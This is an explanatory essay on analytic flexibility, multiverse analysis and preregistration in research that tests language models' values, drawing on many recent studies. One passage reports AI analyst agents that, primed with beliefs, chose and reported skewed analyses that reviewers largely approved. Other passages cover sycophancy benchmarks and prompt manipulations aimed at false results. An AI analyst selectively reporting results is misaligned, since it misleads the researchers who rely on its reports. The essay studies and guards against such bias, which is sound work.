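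There was also no single best configuration to recommend. Configurations that ranked people well on one questionnaire tended to do so on the other, but the correlation was only moderate (0.40). How well a configuration reproduced the spread of answers on one questionnaire was almost unrelated to how well it did so on the other (0.12). A researcher who tunes a configuration on one questionnaire therefore can't assume that it will work well on another. The published version, *The Threat of Analytic Flexibility in Using Large Language Models*, adds a reanalysis of an earlier study by Argyle and colleagues. Across 66 configurations, the correlation between the human and simulated patterns of association ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

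When results vary widely across analyses, some of the variation may reflect real differences between models. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) reports 2,430 configurations of a test for anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls someone's estimate towards it. The results ranged from a reversed effect to one stronger than psychologists usually find in people, so a researcher could have selected configurations to support either conclusion. But the configurations included nine models and five questions, and the models may differ in how susceptible they are to anchoring. To test whether one model has stable values, a researcher should keep the model fixed and vary things that shouldn't matter, such as the wording and the scoring rule.

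A finding can also hold across a large multiverse. Crainic, Yee and Koh, in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, had six models answer three questions from a 2024 US election survey while playing Democrats or Republicans. The 2,592 cells of their multiverse differed in model, persona, question framing, system prompt, temperature and number of worked examples. The simulated parties differed in the expected direction in 95% of specifications for two questions and in 83% for the third.

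The most influential choice depended on the topic. On gun control, question framing explained 16.0% of the variation in answers and the choice of model explained 6.5%, but on the other two questions the choice of model mattered most. The multiverse supports the claim that these models reproduce the direction of partisan disagreement. It doesn't support using them to measure the size of that disagreement, because on well-posed questions the simulated party gap was about 1.7 to 2.2 times as large as the real one.

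### When the choices barely matter

The number of specifications is a poor guide to how demanding a robustness check is. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models to choose between two reasonable actions in 224 scenarios. Half the scenarios set secular values against sacred ones, and half set emancipative values, such as autonomy and equality, against obedience. They ranked the models by how often each chose the secular or emancipative action, then measured how well the rankings agreed across four roles (such as advising someone or judging someone's behaviour) and seven themes. For 11 of the models, they also compared two languages and two temperatures.

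They recalculated this agreement under 48 specifications, varying how they handled refusals, a duplicated scenario, averaging, and scenarios with few valid answers. The results barely changed. For emancipative values across the four roles, Kendall's W ranged from 0.716 to 0.741, and no other range they published was wider.

These choices could have changed little. Refusals and unreadable replies made up 1.8% of the English answers, only one scenario appeared twice, and at temperature 0 the typical model gave the same answer in about 99.5% of repeated runs. The 48 specifications therefore support the useful but modest claim that cleaning the data differently would not have changed the conclusion.

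The researchers' earlier choices about how to collect the answers might have mattered more. They did not reword the scenarios, and in the main test they always presented the two actions in the same order. Where they could identify the secular or emancipative action automatically, it came second in 129 of 141 scenarios. A model that tends to pick the second option would look secular and emancipative in all 48 specifications. The researchers say a pilot found no substantial order effects, but they have no record of how large the pilot was or which models it covered. Their conclusion that the method is robust to incidental changes in prompt wording goes beyond what they tested.

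Changing the model's role had large effects. Across all models, the share of secular or emancipative choices was 0.573 when a model acted as a user's agent and 0.797 when it judged someone else's behaviour. One model, T-Lite, moved from 19th place to 4th on emancipative values when its role changed.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), a preregistered study of safety benchmarks, varied both the test conditions and the analysis. The benchmarks were standard sets of questions about social bias, truthfulness, inappropriate refusals, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Six models answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that organise several calls to a model. The study analysed 60,112 answers.

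Two of the scaffolds each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, has the model answer each part separately, and combines the results. Its effect was significant in all 18 specifications of the main curve, which varied the benchmarks, the models and the treatment of unreadable answers.

A second scaffold, in which another copy of the model criticises the first answer, gave a much less stable result. The main analysis found a small but significant decline in safety. In a broader exploratory curve, 74.2% of 384 specifications showed a significant improvement. That curve covered five models instead of six, which may account for some of the reversal. A paper that ran only one analysis could still have reported the opposite effect.

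Even the map-reduce result, which held in every specification in the main curve, was open to misinterpretation. When map-reduce split a multiple-choice question into parts, it usually left out the answer options. Gringras put them back for five models, which recovered between 40% and 91% of the lost safety in four of them and none in the fifth. Much of the apparent loss therefore came from a change in the question. All 18 specifications shared this change, so comparing them could not have revealed the problem.

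The averages also combined opposite effects in different models. Map-reduce changed the pooled sycophancy score by only 0.4 points, but Claude Opus 4.6 got 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 got 18.8 points better.

Detecting refusals by searching for keywords, instead of using a model as judge, would also have created, reversed or exaggerated four of Gringras's five exploratory findings. In a smaller experiment that he designed in advance but did not preregister, five models answered the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. They scored 19.6 points better on sycophancy when the questions were open-ended. A model judged the open-ended answers and a fixed rule scored the multiple-choice ones, so the gap reflects the scoring as well as the format.

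*I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an earlier account of the study, reported a gap of 16.2 points on the bias benchmark, while the revised paper reported 4.8 points. The figures for the other benchmarks in that experiment are the same in both versions, so the change probably came from how the bias answers were processed and not from new data.

### AI analysts make the search cheap

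AI agents that write and run their own code can now try hundreds of analyses in minutes, which once took a researcher weeks of programming. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, used such agents to study how an analyst's beliefs affect the result. One of their four questions was whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. They gave each agent a short statement of either pro-immigration or anti-immigration beliefs, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and chose one to report.

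The two groups tended to report effects in opposite directions. The gap between their average estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views who analysed the same data. A smaller gap appeared after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any link between immigration and attitudes, so the agents' choices could produce disagreement even when the data contained no real effect.

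Because the agents kept a full record of their work, the researchers could see how the disagreement arose. In the first round, both groups got nearly the same results. Their results diverged as they decided what to try next. One agent took a negative estimate as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare, while another saw almost the same estimate and decided that the analysis needed to control for differences between countries. The agents' choices of which results to report then widened the gap.

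Reviewers had little chance of spotting the problem in the final reports. Across the four questions, a separate AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of 160 analyses. Human experts checked 40 of the analyses, and a majority approved 31 of them. Each agent's run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, or less than two cents per statistical model. At that price, once the hospital researcher had collected the answers, an agent could run all 64 of her pipelines for about a dollar.

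Other experiments suggest that beliefs alone often have a weaker effect. Bertran and colleagues ran AI analysts 4,946 times on three datasets. They told some analysts that the hypothesis was implausible and encouraged others to hunt for supporting results. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between these groups. Describing the hypothesis as plausible rather than implausible made a modest difference. An AI auditor that could read each analyst's full record rejected 57% of the runs from analysts encouraged to hunt for support, compared with 21% from those told the hypothesis was implausible. Access to the record helps, but many selective analyses still passed.

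In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 repeated published analyses under neutral instructions, under instructions to expect a robust finding, or as a sceptical reviewer. Its average estimate came close to the original in 24%, 24% and 28% of studies, respectively, so the framing had no clear effect. The model worked from the full papers, which probably left it fewer choices. If so, a detailed description of the method limits an AI analyst's choices as well as a human's.

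### The m-value

The low cost of AI analysts also makes it easier to check whether someone else's result is unusual. Miao and colleagues propose a measure for this, the m-value, where "m" stands for multiverse. It is the probability that a plausible analysis of the same data would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. Let D be the data, A an analysis drawn at random from the plausible ones, T(D, A) its result, and t₀ the reported result. Then

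m = 2 × min{P(T(D, A) ≤ t₀), P(T(D, A) ≥ t₀)}.

Suppose a researcher reports a consistency score of 0.87, and 8 of 400 plausible pipelines give a score at least that high. The smaller probability is 8/400 = 0.02. Doubling it to allow for extreme results in either direction, as in a two-sided significance test, gives m = 0.04. Unlike a p-value, which compares the result with those the same analysis could give on new data, an m-value compares it with the results of other analyses of the same data. A result can therefore have a tiny p-value and still depend on an unusual pipeline.

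To estimate m-values for the immigration question, Miao and colleagues had agents with favourable, hostile and neutral views generate more than 6,000 specifications, of which 4,392 passed quality checks and review. This cost about $100. If the human researchers had picked their analyses at random from those 4,392, 5% of their results would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for the humans and 16.7% for the agents.

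They interpret this excess as consistent with substantial selective reporting. But about a fifth of the human specifications used methods that the agents had not tried, so some human results may look extreme because the agents explored too narrow a range.

That uncertainty applies to any m-value, because an m-value depends on who or what generates the plausible analyses. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) makes this criticism and adds that a small m-value shows that a result is unusual, but not how strong the evidence is against its null hypothesis. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt their set of analyses with a different company's agent, the m-values of the human results were in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.93). This is reassuring, although two AI agents may share habits that human analysts don't have.

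Habits shared by most agents would be a serious problem in a test of values. If most agents compared value profiles by raw cosine, a score of 0.97 for a coin-flipping model would be typical, and its m-value would not look suspicious. The m-value of a careful researcher who subtracted the average first and got a score near zero would look suspicious instead.

*Inference after coding agents* keeps the agent and its instructions the same, changes the data, and measures how the agent's choice of analysis distorts its p-values when there is no effect to find. This avoids having to list the alternative analyses. A researcher could adapt this to a test of values by giving her AI analyst several hundred sets of answers from a null model, such as one that chooses by coin flip. If the analyst reported stable values in 30% of them, its report of stable values in a real model would be weak evidence,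 even if the analysis looked reasonable.

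## Preregistration: what it prevents and what it does not

A researcher who preregisters a study records her hypotheses, methods and planned analysis in a dated public document before she sees the data, so readers can later compare the plan with her paper. The practice spread through medicine and psychology, where data usually take months to collect. A language model can answer every question in a study within minutes, so a researcher can easily learn the result before she registers the plan.

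### Prediction and postdiction

In *The Preregistration Revolution*, Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017) argue for preregistration by distinguishing prediction, which tests an idea against new data, from postdiction, which explains data the researcher has already seen. Science needs both, but a postdiction presented as a prediction looks better supported than it is. Honest researchers make this mistake because of hindsight bias, the tendency to feel that one expected a result all along.

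In one example, a researcher predicts that a treatment will improve health, measures five outcomes, and decides afterwards that the one that improved was the most relevant. If the treatment does nothing and the outcomes are independent, choosing the outcome this way raises her chance of a false positive from 5% to 23%.

Researchers can still change a registered plan. Nosek and colleagues imagine a scientist who plans to test 100 infants, recruits only 60, and finds that some of them fall asleep. She can exclude the sleeping infants if she reports the change, and readers can judge whether it helped her hypothesis. Without a registered plan, readers might never learn that she had chosen to exclude them.

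### Does it change results?

Published results are less often positive when researchers register their plans. Kaplan and Irvin compared large clinical trials from before and after 2000, when registration became mandatory. Of the earlier trials, 17 of 30 showed a benefit, compared with 2 of 25 later ones. Scheel and colleagues studied Registered Reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the results. Researchers confirmed 44% of their hypotheses in Registered Reports and 96% in ordinary psychology papers.

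Neither comparison proves that registration caused the difference. Trials may have changed in other ways after 2000, and researchers may choose Registered Reports when they expect to find nothing. Comparisons of ordinary preregistered and unregistered studies have given mixed results. Nosek and colleagues acknowledged that there was not yet enough experimental evidence that preregistration makes findings more reproducible.

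Researchers often fail to follow their preregistered plans or to report everything in them. In one sample of preregistered studies that Nosek and colleagues cite, 40% of published papers left out at least one experimental condition and 70% left out at least one outcome. Maziarz's *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* cites a study in which about half of preregistered psychology experiments did not report every planned hypothesis. These figures show that preregistration doesn't ensure full reporting but does let outsiders discover what is missing.

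### The main objections

*Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (Szollosi et al., 2020) argues that a statistical test is only as informative as the link between the statistical model and the theory behind it. If that link is weak, preregistering the test doesn't help, and the paper sees little reason to expect that writing a plan will lead researchers to better theories. The Psychonomic Society's *Psychological science needs theory development before preregistration* adds that psychologists need to explore theoretical ideas as well as data.

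A preregistered test of AI values can still fail to distinguish stable values from random choice. Suppose a researcher registers a raw cosine above 0.9 between a model's hospital and school profiles as the criterion for stable values. A model that chooses by coin flip would pass, since its raw cosine is about 0.97.

Preregistration can't repair such a measure, and Nosek and colleagues claim only that it separates prediction from postdiction. Some researchers say that planning improves their work. In *A survey on how preregistration affects the research workflow* (Sarafoglou, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022), most of the 355 respondents reported or expected positive effects, including better projects. But 299 of them had already chosen to preregister, and researchers' opinions of their own projects are weak evidence that their theories improved. Lakens (2025) replies that critics reject preregistration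 for opposite reasons, which may be true but doesn't answer any particular critic's objection.

*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that preregistration is not necessary for valid statistical inference and can harm it. For example, a researcher might stick to a registered test after discovering that her data violate its assumptions. To avoid this, Nosek and colleagues suggest registering a decision tree that specifies which test she will use in each case. She can also choose the test using a scrambled copy of the data that hides the result.

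Rubin (2025) notes that "confirmatory" and "exploratory" analysis have no agreed formal definitions. A registered plan is still useful because it lets readers see which decisions came before the data.

**Conflicting registered studies.** Maziarz argues that even perfect preregistration would leave a field with contradictory findings. Because journals reward novelty and results often depend on small design choices, research teams have a reason to register designs that differ from published ones and seem likely to give a different answer. He calls this "pre-hacking". For instance, a drug company could register a trial that enrolls only the patients most likely to benefit. Even if each team follows its plan honestly, the literature as a whole will resemble one researcher's search for a publishable result.

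A researcher studying AI values could choose a protocol that suits her hypothesis without running a single trial. *Mind the Gap* reports that dropping neutral answers from the stated preferences greatly raised the match between stated and revealed values, so she could register a protocol that keeps or drops them depending on the result she wants. One remedy is to register a set of defensible pipelines, along with a rule for combining their results. Maziarz also recommends multiverse methods, so he and the advocates of preregistration partly agree on the solution.

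Preregistration can burden exploratory work. In the Psychonomic Society's *Prediction, pre-specification and transparency*, a scientist who builds computational models of reasoning argues that preregistration is an awkward way to make such modeling transparent. Nosek and several co-authors later acknowledged in *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile* that making decisions before an analysis takes practice.

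Advocates reply that researchers can explore freely if they label the work as exploratory. Wagenmakers, Dutilh and Sarafoglou (2018), in *The Creativity-Verification Cycle in Psychological Science*, describe creativity and verification as successive stages that strengthen each other. This answers the worry about discovery better than the worry about time, because someone who finds an odd pattern in a model's choices can report it immediately but needs another study to confirm it.

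### When a trial run costs a dollar

Preregistration works best when the data don't exist yet. With a language model, a researcher can run the whole study, try several analysis pipelines, pick the best, then register it and run the study again. The second run follows a public plan exactly, but the researcher already knew what it would show.

If a psychologist gets a significant result by pure chance, then registers the hypothesis and tests it on new participants, the result will be significant again only 5% of the time. If she instead tests a model that gives identical answers on repetition, she will get the same significant result every time she reuses the prompts. Nosek and colleagues advise laboratories that collect data easily to treat the first experiment as exploratory and register a repeat. With a language model, that advice works only if the repeat uses new material.

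*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* argues that low costs are a reason to preregister, because high costs used to discourage researchers from trying hundreds of versions of an experiment. It disagrees with Horton and fellow economists, who wrote in 2023 that the benefit of preregistration is hard to see when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. The paper points out that reanalysing published studies also costs almost nothing, yet registers for such reviews have wide support.

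The paper proposes a registration template for experiments on AI agents. The table lists the template's main requirements and what each would prevent in a test of values.

| What the researcher records | What she could otherwise do unnoticed |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, sampling settings and retry limits | Switch to a version that answers more consistently |
| Every prompt, word for word | Reword dilemmas until the rankings agree |
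| Rules for refusals and unreadable replies | Drop the answers that spoil the pattern |
| The coding model, its version and its prompt | Try coders until one finds the same values in both settings |
| How many prompts and models she tried beforehand | Present the winner of a search as a first attempt |
| Every variant in a robustness check, with a promise to report them all | Test six models and report the three that agree |

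Researchers must also confirm that data collection has not begun. They may adjust the design after a pilot if they state the rule in advance, for example that they will switch to harder questions if accuracy exceeds 90%. The paper encourages them to keep complete logs, because a company can change a model's behaviour without changing its name.

The template guards against registering an already known result mainly by asking researchers to record earlier trials. This depends on honesty, since nobody outside the laboratory can see a deleted pilot, and the paper acknowledges that researchers can lie. But when an honest researcher writes "we tried 15 prompts", readers have a reason to discount her result that they would not get from the published final code.

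*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a broader protocol for AI evaluations, in which evaluators register a plan and later document and justify any departures from it. The researchers are especially concerned about developers, who have an incentive to report only the tests their own systems do well on.

### Registering for the next model

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a form of preregistration that doesn't depend on researchers reporting earlier trials honestly. The researcher develops her method on current models and registers it in full, with a rule for which future models are eligible. She then runs it on the first eligible model released. She can't have tried her prompts on that model before registering, because it wasn't available yet.

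They tested the idea on two tasks in which an imaginary researcher wants a false result. In one, a model labels 100 scientific peer reviews as human or AI-written. The reviews date from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so every "AI" label should be wrong. In the other, a model reads 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and says which day had fewer calories. The researcher wants the second day to be lower, as if a diet had worked, but there was no diet and the second day was lower in about half the pairs.

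Thomas and colleagues tried 11 configurations. Some prompts hinted at the desired answer or described the diet as promising. Other configurations added examples, changed the sampling settings or presented ten items at once. A configuration counted as successful if the model labelled at least 3% of reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day in at least 53% of pairs. For each success, they checked whether the same configuration succeeded on the next model released. They used 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

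| Task | Successful manipulations | Failed on the next model | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (73.9%) | 53.5% to 87.5% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (72.7%) | 58.2% to 83.7% |

They also followed their own protocol. They registered the experiment on March 25, 2026, after collecting results from 14 of the models, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven manipulations had succeeded on the model released just before registration, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20. This is encouraging, but all seven outcomes come from one new model.

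Under the protocol, at least 60% of manipulations failed even when the hypothetical researcher chose more strategically, registering either the configuration with the strongest effect on the latest model or the one that had succeeded most often across all the models so far. When Thomas and colleagues added real effects to the diary data, a test with the next model detected them about as often as a repeat with the same model. Someone who registered on a random day during the study period would have waited a median of 10.3 days for the next model.

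The failure rates are less impressive when compared with chance. A model that chose between the two days by coin flip would score at least 53 out of 100 about 31% of the time. A success that came from luck would therefore fail to replicate on another coin-flipping model 69% of the time, which is close to the 72.7% failure rate in the diary task.

In the published results for the diary task, a configuration that had succeeded on one model succeeded on the next 27% of the time, compared with 24% for one that had not. Most of the successes therefore look like luck rather than the effect of prompts that reliably pushed models towards a false answer. Thomas and colleagues deliberately chose a low threshold for success, and note that statistical significance would require about 59%. Only two of the 184 usable results reached that level.

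In the review task, the same two figures are 26% and 10%, so the influence of some configurations did carry over. When judging ten reviews at once, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 each labelled 3% as AI-written, Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 13%, and the next model labelled none. If a prompt biased every model in the same way, its influence would carry over every time.

The protocol still protects against luck, which accounts for much of what a researcher can exploit by trying many analyses. But she has to register a method, because using a newer model isn't enough. Four manipulations that had failed on the previous model succeeded on Grok 4.20. A researcher who waited for Grok 4.20 without registering a method could have searched for manipulations that worked and reported one of these four.

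### Why another model can't confirm a claim about this one

Thomas and colleagues use language models as instruments for measuring reviews and diets, so if two models give different measurements of the same thing, at least one is wrong. A test of values studies the model itself, so if Claude Opus 4.6 puts honesty first and Claude Opus 4.7 puts privacy first, both results can be correct.

If a researcher registers a test on Opus 4.6 but runs it on Opus 4.7, she can't tell whether a failure means that her original finding was luck or that the models differ. A success wouldn't rule out luck either, because the finding about Opus 4.6 could have been luck even if the same claim is true of Opus 4.7.

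The protocol does suit some parts of value research. The model that codes the answers is an instrument, so a researcher could register her coding instructions and then code with the first eligible model released afterwards. She could also use new models to test general claims, such as whether more capable models have more coherent preferences.

To test a claim about one model, a researcher has to keep the model fixed and change the questions. The closest equivalent to an unreleased model is a set of dilemmas that nobody has written yet, or a sealed set that she can't put to the model before she registers. Nosek and colleagues recommend a similar method for large datasets, in which the researcher explores one part, registers what she has found, and only then opens the rest.

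*Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* describes a two-stage preregistration form. Researchers answer some questions before they start and the rest after developing their method, but before they open the test data. When six doctoral students tried it, some struggled to fix decisions in advance that they normally made while training a model. The second stage lets researchers make those decisions later without seeing the test data. A researcher studying a model's values could develop her prompts and labels on one set of dilemmas, complete the registration, and then test the same model on another set.

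The new dilemmas must differ from the old ones in more than names and places, or the model will probably just repeat its answers.

### A registered plan that is still circular

A researcher can fix every choice in advance, collect new data, follow her plan exactly and still get a high score from a model that has no values.

1. Use one named version of a model at a fixed temperature, and ask each dilemma once in a new conversation.
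2. Write dilemmas on 100 themes, such as sharing bad news. Each theme has nine hospital dilemmas and nine school dilemmas, and every dilemma sets honesty against privacy.
3. Force a choice between two options, in random order. A fixed key says which option is the honest one.
4. For each theme, calculate the share of honest choices in hospitals and in schools.
5. Drop every theme on which the model favours honesty in one setting and privacy in the other, on the grounds that its two sets of dilemmas probably don't match.
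6. Calculate the correlation between the hospital and school shares across the remaining themes. Call the model's values stable if the correlation is above 0.5 and significant at the 0.05 level.

This plan leaves no room for choice after the data arrive, but step 5 uses the same answers as step 6 and removes the themes that would lower the correlation.

A model that answers by coin flip shows how much this matters. Let x be a theme's hospital share minus 0.5, and y its school share minus 0.5. Across all 100 themes, x and y are unrelated, so their correlation averages zero. Step 5 keeps about 50 themes, and on every one of them x and y have the same sign. The expected product of x and y is then the square of the average size of x, which gives

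correlation ≈ (average of |x|)²/(average of x²) = 0.0187/0.0278 = 0.67.

With 50 themes, a correlation of 0.67 has a p-value far below 0.001. The researcher would report that her preregistered test had confirmed stable values, and she would have followed her plan.

Repeating the study with the same plan wouldn't reveal the error. New coin flips, new dilemmas or a new model would all give about 0.67 again, because step 5 would remove the inconsistent themes each time. The correlation falls to about zero only if someone keeps the themes chosen in the original study, collects new answers on them, and calculates the correlation without dropping any more.

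Nosek and colleagues warn that researchers can build bias into a registered plan, for example by specifying that they will try a series of exclusion rules and stop as soon as one gives p < 0.05. They point out that registration makes such a plan easy to detect. In this case, a reviewer could run the six steps on simulated coin flips and find the problem before the model answered any dilemmas.

The researcher could correct the plan by using one set of dilemmas to choose the themes and another to calculate the correlation. A model that consistently favoured honesty on some themes and privacy on others would still score well.

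## Safeguards for a claim of stable values

Few tests of AI values come with evidence that their scores are reliable. Didenko and colleagues reviewed fourteen instruments for measuring models' values or cultural leanings and found reliability statistics for only three. Researchers can do better by following a procedure that separates the model's contribution to a score from the pipeline's.

### Avoiding selection where possible

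*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* offers a policy for brain imaging that transfers easily to tests of values.

1. Analyse everything if you can. For a test of values, this means scoring every dilemma.
2. If you must select, show that the result is independent of the selection when there is no effect. If it is, use all the data for both.
3. If you can't show this, select on one part of the data and test on another.
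4. If you can't divide the data, simulate the bias and correct for it. As a last resort, mark the affected results in the figures so that readers don't rely on them.

The policy puts the burden of proof on the researcher. She should ask how she can be sure that her selection doesn't bias the result, rather than how it could, because such biases are hard to foresee.

A researcher who worries that some dilemmas are ambiguous can keep them all, accept a noisier score, and report how many the model answered inconsistently. This removes the bias from dropping dilemmas, but not any bias in how she wrote them.

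### Tracing each choice to its data

The researcher can prepare for step 2 with a dependency audit, a list of every choice in the pipeline and the data that informed it. Part of an audit for the hospital and school study might look like this.

| Choice | Data that informed it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Merge "accuracy" and "candour" | Written definitions of the labels | No circularity |
| Drop 6 of 60 dilemmas | The model's answers in both runs | Agreement between those runs is circular |
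| Use layer 14 for the honesty vector | Activations from half of the dilemmas | Test the vector on the other half |
| Report the cosine instead of the rank correlation | Both finished profiles | Report both scores |

An audit takes little time if the researcher keeps the list as she works, but the list is hard to reconstruct later. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* (Makin, Tyson-Carr and colleagues, 2022) describes researchers who switch between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" tests for months, until they no longer know which came first.

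A research team audited its own laboratory's work on how the brain responds to visual symmetry. The team had often chosen which electrodes to analyse after seeing the data, so it repeated the analyses with three fixed sets. The basic response was significant in 169 to 177 of 249 measurements, whichever electrodes the team used. Differences between experimental conditions depended more on the choice of electrodes. Of 40 such effects, 38 were significant with the original electrodes, compared with 35, 33 and 29 with the fixed sets. The set that gave 29 covered a wide area and diluted the signal, so some of the lost effects may be real.

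In an audit, a researcher can list only the influences she notices. If she has read other papers that used the same dilemmas, she may already know which labels produce a tidy result.

### Dividing the scenarios into three sets

Step 3 of the policy needs at least two sets of data. A test of values usually needs three, because researchers design the labels before using them to fit profiles or vectors. They use the first set of scenarios to write labels, merge categories and set exclusion rules. They use the second to fit the profiles or vectors and to choose settings such as the layer. They open the third set only once, after fixing everything else.

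A researcher should put each family of scenarios entirely in one set. A family includes every version of the same basic situation, such as hiding a diagnosis from a relative, even if the names, wording or setting differ. Kriegeskorte and colleagues similarly advise keeping brain-scan measurements with related noise in the same set.

Suppose a model has no general priorities but gives a fixed, arbitrary answer to each family of scenarios. If variants of each family appear in both the training and test data, a program that copies the answer from the most similar training scenario will predict the test answers perfectly, but it will be right only half the time on new families. *The effects of data leakage on connectome-based machine learning models* cites a review that found this kind of leakage between training and test data in 329 papers across 17 fields. The causes included duplicate data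 points and selecting features using both sets together.

The split leaves less data for the final test, and variants add less information than their number suggests. Didenko and colleagues cite a formula from survey research, 1 + ρ(n − 1), for how much grouping inflates the variance of an average, where n is the number of scenarios per family and ρ is the correlation between answers within a family. If the final set has 100 dilemmas in ten families and ρ is 0.5, the variance is 5.5 times larger, so the 100 dilemmas give only about as much information as 18 independent ones. Adding families therefore helps more than adding variants to existing families.

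Cross-validation uses the data more efficiently than a single held-out set. The researcher divides the scenarios into several parts, tests on each part in turn, and uses the rest for selection and fitting. Kriegeskorte and colleagues warn that she must repeat the selection every time, using only the data outside the test part. This suits automated steps better than manual judgements, because a program can choose a layer afresh in each round, but a researcher who has merged labels after reading all the answers can't redo that choice as if she hadn't seen the test part.

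If one team wrote all the scenarios, even a careful split of them won't show whether a pattern depends on how that team wrote them. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict a model's choices from its activations just before it answered. For models trained to follow instructions, the classifiers had a median accuracy of 73% on held-out situations, where guessing would give 50%. On scenarios from a different source, classifiers did slightly worse than a baseline with shuffled labels. A final test should ideally include scenarios that another team wrote.

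### Keeping coders blind

Makin and Orban de Xivry write that one cause of inflated effects is that experimenters know the expected outcome. Researchers can keep a coder blind to the model, the condition and the hypothesis by removing names from the replies and mixing all conditions in random order.

The setting is harder to hide, because a reply that mentions a patient must come from a hospital dilemma. Replacing "patient" and "pupil" with "person" may remove information that the coder needs. The researcher can check whether the replacement hides the setting by asking coders to guess it after they finish. If they guess correctly much more than half the time, she shouldn't describe the coding as blind.

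Blinding prevents expectations from affecting the labels, but it can't correct a bad definition, a coder who overlooks privacy more often in hospital cases, or mechanical errors. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) had models answer dilemmas with a single letter, so a simple program could score the answers without knowing the hypothesis. They warn that such a program can extract an "A" or "B" from a reply that declines to choose.

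### Reporting the discarded answers

Researchers should report how many answers were neutral, refusals or unreadable, and how much these could change the result. If a model gives usable answers to a share c of the questions and favours honesty in a share s of those, its overall share of honesty-favouring answers lies between sc and sc + (1 − c), depending on how it would have answered the rest.

Won and colleagues put 18 dilemmas to Claude Opus 4.8 40 times each through Anthropic's API. The model refused to choose in 74 of the 720 trials, and they excluded those refusals. If 60% of the remaining answers had favoured honesty, the overall share could be from 54% to 64%, depending on how the model would have answered the trials it refused. The range could be much wider for individual dilemmas, since 74 refusals could remove nearly all of the 80 answers to two of them.

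The refusals also depended on the setup. In a separate run, the model refused 85 of 720 choices when it had no system prompt (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model) and none when it had a system prompt typical of AI agents. A refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper describes the setup.

*Value Leakage* (2026) handles a similar problem without discarding data. It compares how long models persist in a task that leads to a donation when the money goes to different recipients. To limit costs, the researchers capped runs at 300 turns, which cut short 106 of 850 runs by Gemini 3.1 Pro. They kept these runs, counted the attempts made before the cutoff, and reported the affected averages as lower bounds. Most of the shortened runs came from the conditions in which the model persisted longest, so dropping them would have hidden some of the effect.

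For a rank correlation, the researcher can bound the score by filling in the missing answers to make it as high as possible, then as low as possible. The range may be too wide to be useful. In *Mind the Gap*, the models gave neutral answers to so many stated-preference questions that bounds on percent agreement would be at least 48 points apart. The researcher should also count neutral answers separately from refusals and errors, because "it depends" may be the model's actual view.

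### Respondents without values

A null model shows what score the pipeline gives when the data contain no real effect. Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend running the complete analysis, including every selection step, on data from a null model. Three artificial respondents are especially useful for tests of values.

The table shows their scores in the hospital and school study, where each value comes first in half of its dilemmas. The third respondent rates every value 9 out of 10, because it cannot express equal endorsement in a forced choice.

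| Artificial respondent | Agreement when repeated | Raw cosine between settings | Centred cosine between settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers by coin flip | 50% | About 0.97 | 0 on average |
| Always picks the first option | 100% | 1.00 | Undefined |
| Endorses every value equally | 100% | 1.00 | Undefined |

The undefined scores need checking because software may replace them with a number. Many sorting programs break ties by keeping items in their original order. If every value ties, such a program will list the values in the same order for both settings, and the rank correlation will be 1.00.

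Real models sometimes resemble these respondents. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found that when the options were in random order, base models (those not yet trained as assistants) gave close to uniformly random survey answers, whatever the question. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) measured the effect of option order and acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement. In two Llama 2 models, the order effect was much larger than the acquiescence effect, which had opposite directions in the two models.

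Showing each option first half the time is the usual remedy for order effects, but it can hide them. Won and colleagues gave nine models 20 copies of each dilemma in each order and measured how strongly each model committed to one side, from 0 for an even split to 1 for complete commitment. DeepSeek-V4-Flash mostly gave the same letter in both orders on all 18 dilemmas, so its choices cancelled out and it scored 0.06, close to the score of a neutral model. With reasoning enabled, it scored 0.63.

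To detect this, they count the dilemmas on which a model's most common letter is the same in both orders, and report the count alongside the commitment score. The same count is needed for a model that answers at random, because it will sometimes repeat a letter by luck. With 20 answers per order, each letter has a 41.2% chance of winning a majority, and the rest are ties. The same letter will therefore win in both orders 2 × 0.412² = 34% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 favored the same letter in both orders on 11 of 18 dilemmas, which is more than chance would explain. Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 9 of 18, which was not clearly above chance.

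Won and colleagues also suggest reporting commitment on the remaining dilemmas, where Opus scored 0.62, compared with 0.34 overall. This excludes the dilemmas on which the two orders cancel out, and they acknowledge that the higher figure is not an unbiased substitute for the overall score.

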